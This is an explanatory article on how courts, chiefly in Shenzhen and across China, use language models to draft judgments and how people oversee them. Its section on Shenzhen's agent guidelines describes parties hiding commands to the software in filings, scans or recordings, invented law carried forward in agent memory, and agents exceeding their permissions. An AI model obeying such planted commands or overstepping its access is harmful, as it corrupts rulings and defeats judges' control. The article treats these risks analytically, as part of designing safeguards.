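# Oversight of AI systems that draft court judgments

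## How a court judgment is drafted and where AI enters

A judgment is the document in which a court settles a dispute and gives its reasons. Judges write judgments alone or with the help of clerks. Courts in several countries now also use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write parts of them. Some courts have built their own systems, while elsewhere a judge has opened a chatbot account. In both cases the software is a drafting system, meaning that it writes text for a judgment or court order. Oversight is what people do to keep this text correct and to keep the decision with the judge. It ranges from testing the software before a court adopts it to hearing an appeal against the signed ruling.

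### What a judgment contains, and why courts give reasons

Formats differ between countries, but most judgments have the same four parts. The facts cover who the parties are, what happened and which evidence the court accepts. The issues are the questions of fact or law on which the parties disagree. The reasons explain how the facts and the law lead to the result. The outcome states who wins and what the court orders, which in a debt case may take one line after ten pages of reasons.

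The losing party has the most obvious use for those ten pages. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2026) explains that in English law, reasons exist to let that party know why it lost and consider an appeal. *The Constitutional Duty to Give Reasons for Judicial Decisions* (Beck, 2017) gives a fuller account, taken from an Australian appeal judge. Reasons show the parties how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, let higher courts and the public scrutinise the decision, and indicate how courts will probably decide similar cases later. *The quality of judicial decisions* (2008), by the Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, adds that a judge who must give reasons has to respond to the parties' submissions, and therefore calls reasons "a safeguard against arbitrariness".

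Judges also believe that having to explain a decision improves it. Beck quotes Murray Gleeson, later Chief Justice of Australia, who argued that people who must explain their decisions are more likely to make reasonable ones. In an English appeal ruling that Legal Action Group reproduces, the court held that the duty "concentrates the mind". These are judges' observations about their own work, not measurements. If they are right, software that writes the reasons saves judges labour but also removes some of the thinking that improves their decisions.

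### Who writes the draft

*Judicial Assistants in Europe* (Sanders, 2020) compared 37 Council of Europe member states and found that in most of them, legally trained assistants help draft complete judgments. In Switzerland and some Dutch courts, assistants regularly draft all judgments. Judges in the United Kingdom object to the practice, and assistants there may only read a draft and suggest improvements. American law clerks regularly draft opinions.

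Courts that rely on assistants have developed practices to keep the judge in charge. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court keeps assistants out of the room where judges deliberate. The official reason is confidentiality, but Sanders points out that judges also have to know their cases, because no assistant is there to fill gaps in their knowledge. The CCJE's *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019) sets out the general rule that assistants support judges without replacing them, and that the draft must build on the judge's own decision-making in every aspect of the case.

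### From case file to signature

A case reaches the judge as a file containing the claim, the defence, letters, contracts, and perhaps photographs and expert reports. A language model can search and summarise it. In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a US federal trial judge, describes trying this on a Texas voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. A commercial tool called Merlin answered a question about kerbside voting within seconds, with links to the testimony. An intern's summary of one witness's evidence on the same subject was more focused, and Rodriguez thought it more useful for pasting into an opinion.

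Before the hearing, the judge works out what the parties dispute. US judges are trying AI to prepare histories of the proceedings and questions to ask in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). After the hearing, the judge sorts the issues and researches the law, and a model can outline the judgment and search for statutes and precedents. The judge then decides the case, after deliberating with colleagues if there is a panel, and someone writes the facts and the reasons. A model can write reasons for a result that the judge supplies, and it can also propose the result.

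Checking is the last stage of drafting. Software can polish the language, flag inconsistent dates, and test whether a cited case supports the sentence that relies on it. Rodriguez's chambers use a tool called Clearbrief to check citations in this way. Once the judge signs, the text is the court's, regardless of who or what wrote it.

US federal judges who use AI do so mostly in the early steps of preparing a judgment. In late 2025, Northwestern University researchers surveyed 502 randomly selected federal judges, and 112 replied. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 30% of users used it most often for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing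 documents, while under 5% used it to draft and edit or to inform decisions. These figures are rough because more than three quarters of the judges did not reply. Judges who draft with a chatbot may also have been less likely than others to reply.

### How a language model writes, and why it invents

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece based on the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model does not look anything up when it generates text this way. A legal citation might consist of two surnames, a year, a court's initials and a number. A model trained on many thousands of citations can generate an invented one, which has the correct form but refers to no real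 case. Invented quotations and facts arise in the same way. Researchers call the general fault hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes it as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' false answers partly to statistics. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it can only reproduce the ones that appeared often enough in its training text. The paper calculates that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. Case law is probably similar, because thousands of texts discuss a famous constitutional ruling, while a local court's decision about a broken boiler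 may appear once or never.

The other part of their explanation is the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Models have improved since then, but *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) still describes invented information as routine in even the most sophisticated ones.

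Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to abstain. In a court, abstaining would mean deferral, where the system leaves a question to the judge instead of drafting an answer. Deferral works only if the system is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be correct.

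Many legal tools add retrieval, which means the software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can draw on them in its answer. This makes the model less likely to invent material and lets the judge click through to the source. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* reports that some judges load court rules into a closed collection and instruct the system to answer only from those rules, cite them and acknowledge uncertainty.

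But even with search, the model still generates its answer piece by piece and can misstate a genuine passage. The search can also miss the relevant page. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing conclusive, the usual way of scoring models still rewards a guess.

Rodriguez asked Merlin, which then ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now outdated, for a draft opinion on one restriction on canvassing. Only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant, and some of the rest dealt with parties no longer in the case. The draft applied the strict legal test that the plaintiffs had argued for. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspects that the software used it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A check for invented sources would not have detected such an influence, because every document in the collection was real.

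### One rent dispute, drafted twice

In decide-first drafting, the judge decides the outcome and the AI system then writes reasons for it. In draft-first drafting, the system proposes an outcome or reasons before the judge has decided. A hypothetical case shows how much the order matters.

The heating in a rented flat fails on 1 November. The tenant emails the landlord that day, but the heating stays off until the end of January, and the tenant withholds 300 euros from each of three months' rent. The landlord sues for the 900 euros. The exhibits include a photograph of a text message from mid-December in which the tenant turns a plumber away. Suppose the law allows a lower rent while the heating is off, unless the tenant obstructs the repair.

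Under decide-first drafting, the judge reads the file, hears both sides and concludes that the tenant could pay less until the plumber came, but not afterwards, and so owes 450 euros. The judge enters that result with a one-line explanation, the system returns four pages of reasons that match it, and the judge signs. But the system could have produced four equally smooth pages to justify a debt of 900 euros, or no debt at all. Suppose the tenant had testified that the plumber turned up unannounced at ten at night. A judge writing the reasons by hand would have to explain why that made no difference, and might find that it did. The system instead supplies its own explanation, perhaps that the tenant could have offered another appointment, and the judge signs a reason that played no part in the decision.

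In draft-first drafting, the system processes the file before the judge has formed a view. The software fails to extract the text from the photograph, so the draft omits the plumber and proposes that the tenant owes nothing. The judge's starting figure is now zero. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or draft on a later judgment, so a judge who does find the message might raise the sum only to 200 euros instead of 450. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its omissions, without enough checking. Here it would mean that the judge sees no mention of obstruction in a tidy draft and never opens the photographs. Bail hearings in Kentucky provide some evidence of how far real judges follow a machine's advice.

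In 2019, the CCJE described two dangers of having human assistants draft judgments. A complete draft can steer the judge's thinking. If the judge instead forms a first view and then hands over the drafting, the judge may never get to know the case properly, or notice that closer work would have changed that view. Deciding before the draft is written does at least leave the outcome to a human, and courts in Shenzhen, China, follow this order with their AI system.

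It also lets a conclusion slip into the instructions. For a second attempt, Rodriguez asked Merlin for facts "showing how" the Texas law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. He had already published his ruling, and he found the new examples specific and accurate. But that part of the request covered only evidence for one side, and a judge who had not yet ruled would also have needed the contrary evidence.

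### Oversight before, during and after drafting

Before deployment, a court can test a system on past cases and approve it for particular tasks. A judge who uses a private chatbot account bypasses this stage. During drafting, oversight consists of the judge checking the draft against the case file, opening its sources and rewriting it. This is the only check that can cover every judgment, but it takes up the time the court hoped to save.

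After a judgment is issued, an appeal can correct a mistake, but only if the losing party notices it and can afford to pursue it. Few will appeal over 450 euros. Courts can also keep a usage log, which records what the user asked the system, what it returned and what the judge changed. They can also commission an audit, in which someone other than the user checks the system and its use through tests, logs or sampled cases. An audit could find a small error that recurs in a thousand rent cases.

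The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) holds that judicial independence requires the quality of an individual decision to be assessed only through appeals and other legal remedies. Auditors of court systems can respect this principle by assessing the software and not the judge, but the two are hard to separate when the sample consists of signed judgments.

### Supervising a machine and supervising a clerk

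Many judges already sign text that other people drafted, and the rule that the decision stays with the judge applies reasonably well to AI drafting systems too. The habits judges use to supervise clerks apply less well, partly because AI is faster. A clerk's working day limits how much the judge has to review, whereas Merlin generated 1,685 summaries to produce a single twelve-page answer. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re predicts that AI will make opinions cheaper and more widely available, and often less deliberative.

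When AI drafts a judgment, good prose is also no longer a useful sign that the drafter understood the case. A junior lawyer who has not understood a case often shows it in the writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how examiners for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, marked rulings that language models had written for its entrance examination. One verdict was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 wrote the most polished text, but the examiners found that it had invented a problem that was not in the case. Newer models are more capable, but they write at least as smoothly, so their prose still doesn't show whether they understood the case.

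AI systems and clerks also make different mistakes. A tired clerk may misread a date or forget a witness, but seldom invents a precedent, as an AI system can. Anyone with a legal database can catch an invented precedent, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory regards slanted framing as the more serious problem. Its example is a request for a legal framework on employment discrimination, where the answer may favour the defence because more defence-side commentary is available online. A slant in a widely used model could affect every court that uses it, whereas one clerk's leanings affect one judge's drafts.

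A judge can ask a clerk why the draft leaves out the plumber. The clerk can remember the reason, admit the gap or argue back, and is bound by professional rules. A model asked the same question generates a plausible explanation that may not match how it produced the draft. The instructions, the retrieved passages and the successive versions of the draft are more reliable evidence, if the court has kept them.

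## Shenzhen: a language model that writes the reasons after the judge decides

Courts in Shenzhen, a southern Chinese city of about 18 million people, have used an AI drafting system since June 2024. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which also hears appeals from the city's district courts, built the system with a Chinese AI company. Judges decide the outcome and the system then writes the reasons, so this is decide-first drafting across a whole city. The system had helped write 678,000 documents by September 2026, according to a white paper the court published that month, cited in *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026).

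### How the court built the system

The project began in 2023, when Shenzhen's judges had too many cases and ChatGPT had just appeared. In its 2022 opinions on judicial AI (最高人民法院, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*), the Supreme People's Court had also urged courts to use the technology in their work.

Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from its early days, describes how the system was built in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The court paid for the work and lent 11 judges full time, who acted much like product managers at a technology company. The developers took a leading Chinese language model of the day and trained it further on legal material, including every law and regulation in force, the Supreme People's Court's interpretations of them, published judgments, and legal books and articles.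 At launch, the training text came to about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was about the size of GPT-3.5. The developers have since updated the underlying models several times.

The system also retrieves material from an official legal database. Liu thinks this works better in China than it would in a country that relies on precedent. Chinese judgments base their reasons on statutes and do not cite earlier cases, so the model has fewer chances to invent a reference. Many judges told him that it almost never gets a statute wrong, and he considers the risk of factual errors very low. But this is the impression of users, not a count of errors, and a draft can quote the right statute and apply it to the wrong date. Liu is also no longer an outside observer, since he co-wrote the court's guidelines on AI agents.

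The court tested the first part, which checks new claims, in January 2024. On 28 June it opened the full system for all civil and commercial cases, and later added administrative and criminal ones. The system now covers more than 90% of case types. According to 吴, the developers had split a judge's work into 5 stages and 85 procedures and asked what a machine could take over in each procedure.

### From filing to draft judgment

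A new claim goes first to a filing module, which checks whether it meets the requirements for registration. A reading module then extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index, which the judge checks and corrects. The white paper reports that in some cases this cuts up to a day's reading to tens of minutes.

Before the hearing, the system lists the points in dispute and drafts questions for the judge to ask. The court thinks these questions help junior judges most. During the hearing, the system records what both sides say and checks it for ambiguities. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi describes a case in which the system detected inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. Fu asked about them in court, and the long-running dispute ended in one hearing.

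After the hearing, the judge settles the facts, the law and the outcome, and the system then drafts the judgment to match. 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for Hong Kong legislators about to visit the court, adds that the system compares material in the case and flags anything doubtful for the judge to resolve, and that another module monitors each case from stage to stage.

The software has therefore already summarised the file, named the issues and suggested questions before the judge decides anything. In the rent dispute, a reading module that missed the photographed message would leave the plumber out of both the disputed points and the suggested questions. Having the judge decide first keeps the software from suggesting a result, but an omission like this could still lead the judge to the wrong decision, so the judge still has to look at the photographs.

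Shenzhen's system makes drafts traceable by linking legal content to its source and logging its own analysis, the points at which the judge made a decision, and related operations. It runs on a closed network with no internet connection. A full-time safety officer can review the system independently and holds a veto.

According to the white paper figures that 吴 gives, the system had carried out 35 million tasks, helped to read 609,000 files and assisted in 269,000 hearings by the end of August 2026. These figures all measure use. Data on how often judges changed a draft, and whether they changed the substance or the wording, would be far more informative about oversight. The court could probably work this out from its logs.

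### Decide, draft, revise

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li 2025, *Journal of Legal Analysis*) describes the judges' routine as three steps. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for that decision, and the judge revises the reasoning to produce the final judgment. The observations come from Liu's visits to about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024, when the system was new.

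They expect this pattern to survive any advance in AI, because judges, not machines, are responsible for judgments. In China, judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life. In the 第一财经 interview, Liu predicted that the pattern would last at least ten years, giving the further reason that models cannot yet judge facts or weigh complex evidence. That reason may not hold for ten years, because models are improving quickly.

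Responsibility is the better argument, but it only determines who is to blame for a bad judgment. A judge with three cases to close today can ask the system for an outcome before deciding the case, sign the result and still be fully responsible for it. The court's own guidelines on agents list this as a risk and give the example of a judge who simply orders the software to "generate the judgment". So the three steps describe how judges were working in 2024, and a court that wants judges to keep following them has to enforce them.

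### The echo of a first view

Liu and Li also draw on behavioural research to argue that the three steps can make a judge's mistakes worse, because the model's reasoning strengthens whatever the judge already believed. A judge forms a first view and gives it to the system. The system selects the facts and law that support it and returns a well-organised argument. The judge reads this, finds the case stronger than expected, and edits the wording. As in the rent dispute, the judge never has to deal with a fact that doesn't fit the first view. Liu calls the effect an echo of bias.

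Judges could sign more wrong judgments even if the model makes no errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that judges' first views are wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If writing the reasons themselves leads them to notice four of these errors, they sign six wrong judgments. If they edit the model's draft instead and notice only one, they sign nine.

Liu thinks the danger grows as models get better at legal argument. A clumsy draft gives the judge something to object to. Invented citations, by contrast, should become rarer as models improve.

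The effect may not be large. Judges who write by hand can also convince themselves that a bad decision is right, and many already have an assistant write the reasons. The revision step gives the judge another look at the case, and the system's questions before and during the hearing may correct some first views before the judge settles on them. The key question is whether judges catch fewer of their own mistakes with the model than without it.

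Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges and call the evidence mixed, so it neither clearly supports nor refutes their argument. *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), an article in the University of Hong Kong magazine HKU Bulletin, slightly overstates the evidence when it reports a finding that language models may reinforce judicial bias. It quotes Liu on why they might: "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". In June 2026, Liu told 第一财经 that the idea still lacked sufficient evidence and was mostly a researcher's worry.

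Court records could provide further evidence. If judges who write their own reasons change the outcome before signing in, say, 4% of cases, and judges who receive a draft do so in 1%, receiving a draft probably makes judges less likely to reconsider. The comparison would need similar cases in both groups and a check on whether the changes were improvements. Shenzhen already logs the judge's decision points, so it may have half the data needed.

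### What 744 cases per judge can show

The court's best-known figure is that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* takes this figure from the court's own social media post, and also reports the court's claim that its average was 261 cases per judge above Guangdong province's. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) gives the national average for 2024 as 354.

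The 50% increase is large, but it compares a court with itself a year earlier, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. The white paper credits the improvement jointly to AI, new case management, more specialised trial work and better staff motivation. Motivated judges may have closed more cases by working longer hours, without spending less time on each case.

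A comparison with courts that did not have the system would help. The provincial average of 483 cases per judge in 2025 (744 minus 261) could serve as a rough one, but it covers only a single year. If the average was, say, 400 in 2024, judges elsewhere in the province also sped up considerably, and the software explains less of Shenzhen's increase. A trial in Pakistan avoided this problem by randomly choosing which judges got an AI assistant.

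The mix of cases may also have changed. Some Shenzhen judges who handle only small loan disputes told Liu that they had little use for the system, because such cases rarely need complicated reasoning. These cases also close quickly, so if lenders filed many more of them in 2025, the average per judge would have risen even without AI. The system also helps mediators settle disputes out of court, and this could change which cases reach a judge.

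The size of the increase also depends on which judges the court counts. Newsgd reported in 2024 that the city had 1,173 judges, who handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. The court's later figure implies only 495 each for 2024. "Handled" may include cases still open at the end of the year, but if 600 were the right baseline, the increase would be about a quarter instead of a half. The white paper's total of 773,828 closed cases for 2025, divided by 744 cases per judge, implies about 1,040 judges, not 1,173.

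The first figures after the launch have the same problem. From July to September 2024, the courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while closures per judge rose by 48.5%. If both figures cover the same cases, the per-judge figure counts about 12% fewer judges than a year earlier. Those judges did close more cases each, but the 31% rise better reflects the increase in the courts' output. Much of the jump also appeared within three months of the launch, when many judges were still learning to use the software.

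A rough calculation shows that the time savings are at least possible, but they should worry anyone interested in oversight. With 250 eight-hour working days a year, a judge has about four hours per case when handling 495 cases and two hours and 40 minutes when handling 744, a difference of 80 minutes. Newsgd reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes, so drafting alone could supply about two thirds of the saving, but only if checking the draft takes almost no time. A judge who spent half an hour comparing it with the file would lose more than half of the time saved on drafting.

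None of these figures measures whether the judgments are right. The closest substitutes are appeals, which fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed decisions or sent them back, which fell by 65%, according to 吴, who cites the white paper. These falls are hard to dismiss, because if the software were producing many obvious mistakes, losing parties would probably appeal more and higher courts would overturn more decisions.

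Less obvious mistakes could still get through. A party who would have appealed a thinly reasoned judgment may accept one with four pages of fluent reasons, even if the outcome is wrong. The Intermediate Court uses the same system when it hears appeals from the district courts, so both levels can miss the same mistake. The reforms that raised output may also have reduced appeals, perhaps by settling more disputes early. To measure error directly, the court could give independent judges a random sample of signed judgments with the full case files, and ask them to look for wrong facts, missed arguments and unsupported conclusions.

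### Rules for AI agents

In 2026, the court added agents to the system. An agent is software that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other tools to carry them out. Some extract facts and do legal calculations for particular kinds of case. Others follow a case through the procedure, send reminders and, once the judge confirms, prepare routine documents or archive a closed file.

*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026) sets out guidelines for AI agents in the judicial field. 孟 and 刘 (Liu Zhuang) wrote it for the court, the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), Tsinghua University's Institute for Internet Justice and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty. SRIBD's English summary, *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, mentions OpenClaw as an example of the autonomous agents that made such rules urgent. The guidelines offer courts and developers general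 standards, with no penalties for breaking them.

They begin with four principles. AI remains an auxiliary tool, it should fit closely into the way judges already work, a named human stays responsible, and court data stays secure throughout. The guidelines then describe four risks:

- **Loss of judicial authority.** A judge may hand over the examination of evidence or the finding of facts, until a chain of agents is in effect deciding the case.
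- **Corrupted instructions.** A party can hide commands to the software in a filing, a scan or an audio recording. Filings may also contain invented statutes or cases, and an agent with long-term memory could carry them into later cases.
- **Irregular procedure.** An agent may call an outside tool, or build its own, and nobody may be able to check whether the steps followed the court's rules.
- **Loss of control.** An agent with too many permissions can trigger a step in a live case or reach data it should not see, and one faulty agent can pass its error to others.

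Four prohibitions address these risks. The most important for drafting is that no agent may exercise decision-making power. Judges must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. The prohibition makes the habit of deciding before drafting a technical requirement. The system must block requests for a suggested judgment or a "one-click" conclusion, and a multi-step agent must stop at every key decision for a human to confirm.

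Another prohibition covers unchecked data. Agents generally may not take raw court filings as direct input, so software must first extract structured information from them. This makes it harder for a party to hide commands in a filing, but the extraction can also lose evidence. Developers must clear an agent's memory between tasks and keep cases separate. The remaining prohibitions bar agents from using unapproved tools and bar anyone from bypassing the security controls.

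The guidelines require courts to record everything an agent does, including each use of a tool, and to monitor it in real time. If a tool behaves unexpectedly, the system must interrupt the task, return to a safe state and notify the responsible judges. If an agent produces output in the wrong format, takes too long or reports confidence below a set threshold, the system must pause the agent and every later step that depends on it, and call in a human.

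The confidence rule is a basic form of deferral. It depends on calibration, but the guidelines set no threshold and no test of whether an agent's stated confidence is accurate. These triggers would also miss a persuasive argument for the wrong outcome, because it would be on time and in the right format, and the agent might state high confidence in it. The four risks do not include the echo that Liu and Li describe, even though Liu co-wrote the guidelines. The guidelines' central rule is that the judge decides and the agent executes, which is the order in which the echo would arise.

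The courts' own technical and trial-management departments are responsible for approving the tools and reviewing them later. The guidelines do not call for an outside audit or require a court to tell the parties that a model wrote the reasons.

Outsiders need the judgments to check the results, but China publishes fewer than it used to. The number that courts put online each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then recovered to almost 11 million by 2025. Liu told 第一财经 that courts should publish all of them so that the public can scrutinise the use of AI. Researchers could then search thousands of rulings for repeated phrases, contradictions and misapplied statutes, though they would still need access to the case files to find omitted evidence.

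### Taking the system to other cities

According to Zheng, the Shenzhen court has said that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. The Supreme People's Court has already built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform and set up a joint innovation base in Shenzhen. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (百姓关注, September 2026) reported that the trial run covered 23 intermediate and local courts in 11 provinces, the same number AsiaNews had given in the spring.

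Other courts may gain less from the system than Shenzhen did. Shenzhen's judges had unusually heavy caseloads and a local technology industry to draw on, and 40 of them helped to develop the software while more than 300 helped to test it. Liu says that many judges still resisted at first because learning a new way of working took effort, although most accepted it once they had tried it. Courts in central and western China often have fewer cases and incomplete electronic files, and the reading module can't summarise documents that exist only on paper. Liu questions whether these courts need the system enough to justify the cost of the computing.

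A gradual expansion could also provide the comparison that Shenzhen's own figures lack. If the Supreme People's Court chose at random which courts start first, researchers could compare output and errors between those courts and the ones still waiting. They would have to collect the figures before the waiting courts received the system too.

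## China's national court AI and the Supreme People's Court's rules

The national platform that took over Shenzhen's functions is part of a much older programme called smart courts. The programme's early tools mostly searched past judgments, recommended similar cases and warned when a decision looked unusual. Systems that write whole judgments came later, and the Supreme People's Court is still drafting its rules for them.

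### From databases to every judge's desk

A district court in Zibo, Shandong province, used sentencing software as early as 2006, according to *China* (2025), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice by the Blavatnik School of Government. Other courts followed with their own systems. *Informatization of Chinese Courts in 2019 and Outlook for 2020*, by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls 2019 the first year in which smart courts moved from "initial formation to full development".

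By 2022, the network reached the desk of every working judge, according to Xu Jianfeng, who directed the Supreme People's Court's information centre. Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the system searched for relevant cases, recommended laws, drafted documents and corrected apparent human errors in verdicts. Xu and his colleagues claimed that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours from 2019 to 2021. They were describing their own system, and citizens probably saved much of that time by filing cases online, which needs little AI.

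Similar-case recommendation software extracts the main facts from a case file and searches for past judgments that share them. The high court of Inner Mongolia uses Faxin Zhitui, which searches more than 120 million judgments and produces a report of similar cases, relevant statutes and other lawsuits involving the same parties. The aim is to help judges treat similar cases alike, not to supply precedents for them to cite.

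### How a machine warns a judge

Software that can find similar cases can also measure how far a judge departs from them. The Blavatnik School of Government describes a platform at the high court of Jiangsu province that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the one the judge has chosen. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

Suppose similar drunk-driving cases led to an average of two months' detention, and a judge chooses three. That is 50% above the average, so a threshold of 30% would trigger a warning. The judge may have misread the blood test or taken a bribe, and the warning could expose either. But the judge may instead have chosen a longer sentence because the driver had two children in the back seat. If the software does not record passengers, it compares the case with milder ones and flags a reasonable sentence.

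Here the oversight runs the other way, with a machine checking the judge. How much pressure this creates depends on who sees the warning. If only the judge sees it, the judge just has to look at the file again. But the Supreme People's Court treats these warnings as a management tool. Its 2022 policy on judicial AI lists them alongside automatic searches for irregular conduct and the prevention of corruption. The official English translation uses the unclear phrase "warning deviation of adjudicative criteria", while the Chinese text refers plainly to warnings about how far a judgment deviates.

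Chinese judges also work under close human supervision. Court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, equal to about 39% of the number courts closed that year, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. The report describes a new national platform, nicknamed "one network", that connects case management with staff management and shifts supervision from after a case ends to warnings while it is under way. Zhu and Finder explain in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) that the platform allows supervision of every case from start to finish.

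It is unclear whether departure warnings count in a judge's appraisal, but judges have reason to assume they might, because every court has a committee that evaluates its judges. A judge may have to explain a sentence that departs from the average, but not one that follows it, even if the case was unusual. If judges move their sentences towards the prediction over time, the next version of the software will be trained on a narrower range of sentences and may flag smaller departures.

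The warnings offer little protection against a drafting system's mistakes. A model trained on the same past judgments will tend to propose a typical sentence, so its draft would rarely trigger a warning even if it ignored the children in the car.

Shanghai's courts built their supervision tools first. Jia Yu's *论数字法院* (2024), a journal article on "digital courts", describes continuous quality checks and risk warnings, and says the judge's central role must not change. According to a later Shanghai court tender, the city's system had mainly flagged flaws in cases for supervisors since 2023, and the courts now wanted to extend it to help judges while they work. A prompt that reaches judges before they sign is more useful than a flaw recorded against them afterwards, provided they can freely dismiss the prompt.

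### Generated judgments in Suzhou and Hainan

In the second half of 2023, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court in Jiangsu tested generative AI on drafting judgments in disputes over loans, employment and housing leases. The system worked from the electronic case file and a collection of legal knowledge. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"* reports the best-known result, which is that the drafts reached 70% "completeness", though the headline calls this accuracy. The figure probably means that judges still had to supply about 30% of a judgment, and it doesn't measure how much of the rest was right.

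The court's accuracy figure of over 95% covered only the passages on the parties and the facts. If the figure means that 95% of individual statements were correct, a rent judgment with 20 of them would contain one error on average. If errors occur independently, nearly two in three such judgments would contain at least one. Newer models should do better, and a court could show this by publishing the number of errors per judgment and how many of them judges caught.

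The high court of Hainan province claims large time savings from a system that extracts key facts and helps draft judgments. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that producing a judgment takes over 50% less time, writing it takes 70% less, and drafting procedural documents takes up to 90% less. The first figure may be lower because it includes work other than writing. Like Shenzhen's figures, these don't measure the time spent checking drafts or the quality of the judgments.

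### The adoption figures for 2023

Sprick reports in *AI for China's Courts* that over 97% of Chinese courts used automatic case recommendation, 91% used smart sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI, based on a 2023 report on the development of court information technology. The generative AI figure is surprising because Suzhou was only starting its pilot that year and needed permission from the provincial high court.

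The report's date makes the figure even less likely. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publishes reports on court technology, each covering the previous year. China Daily's *Report issued on judicial digital advancement* (2023) describes one from May 2023 that assessed courts in 2022. If this is the report behind Sprick's figures, the figures cover a year in which ChatGPT existed for only the last month.

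The 98% figure probably refers to older software that fills in a template with names, dates and sums from the case file. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 policy lists the "assisted generation" of legal documents among its uses of AI, and a translator could easily turn a similar phrase into "generative AI". The other two figures are more plausible because those tools had existed for years, but a court can be counted as a user even if few of its judges use the tool.

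### The Faxin model

The Supreme People's Court introduced its first large language model of its own, the Faxin Legal Foundation LLM, in November 2024. Sprick lists four sources of training data:

- **China Judgments Online**, the public database, with almost 160 million decisions.
- **The People's Court Case Database**, a collection of cases that the Supreme People's Court selects and edits as examples for judges.
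- **Faxin**, a legal library of statutes, official documents, cases and academic writing.
- **The Court Answers Platform**, where court staff ask how to apply the law and receive official guidance.

The sources differ greatly in size and authority. The case database had about 5,300 entries by the end of 2025, and the answers platform had about 890,000 responses. Zhu and Finder note that the public cannot read most of these responses. A model could therefore repeat an internal interpretation that a litigant's lawyer cannot find.

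The e-book division of the People's Court Press manages the project. A Tsinghua University laboratory and ModelBest, a company with roots in the university, developed the model from ModelBest's MiniCPM. ModelBest's investors include Huawei and the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen.

It is unclear how the developers tested Faxin. A court deciding whether to use it would need to know how often it misstates a statute, leaves out evidence or writes reasons that do not support the outcome. It is instead marketed as a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". Several Chinese benchmarks test whether language models handle sensitive subjects in the approved way, but Sprick could not find out whether the court used any of them.

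LawBench, a benchmark led by a Nanjing University laboratory, comes closer to measuring legal skill. It tests whether models can remember the law, understand legal texts and apply the law to a case. The models did very well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, and fairly well at identifying legally relevant events. They did much worse at citing specific articles of law or applying them accurately. Faxin's results are not public.

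These scores are probably out of date. LawBench dates from 2023, and Sprick's essay, which came out of a July 2025 workshop, doesn't date the results. Shenzhen's judges rarely see errors in statutes, probably in large part because their system uses retrieval.

A model can learn from past cases that a certain kind of theft usually leads to eight months in prison without being able to identify which article of law requires it. This matters for oversight because that knowledge is enough to flag sentences that depart from past cases, but not to write the reasons for a judgment.

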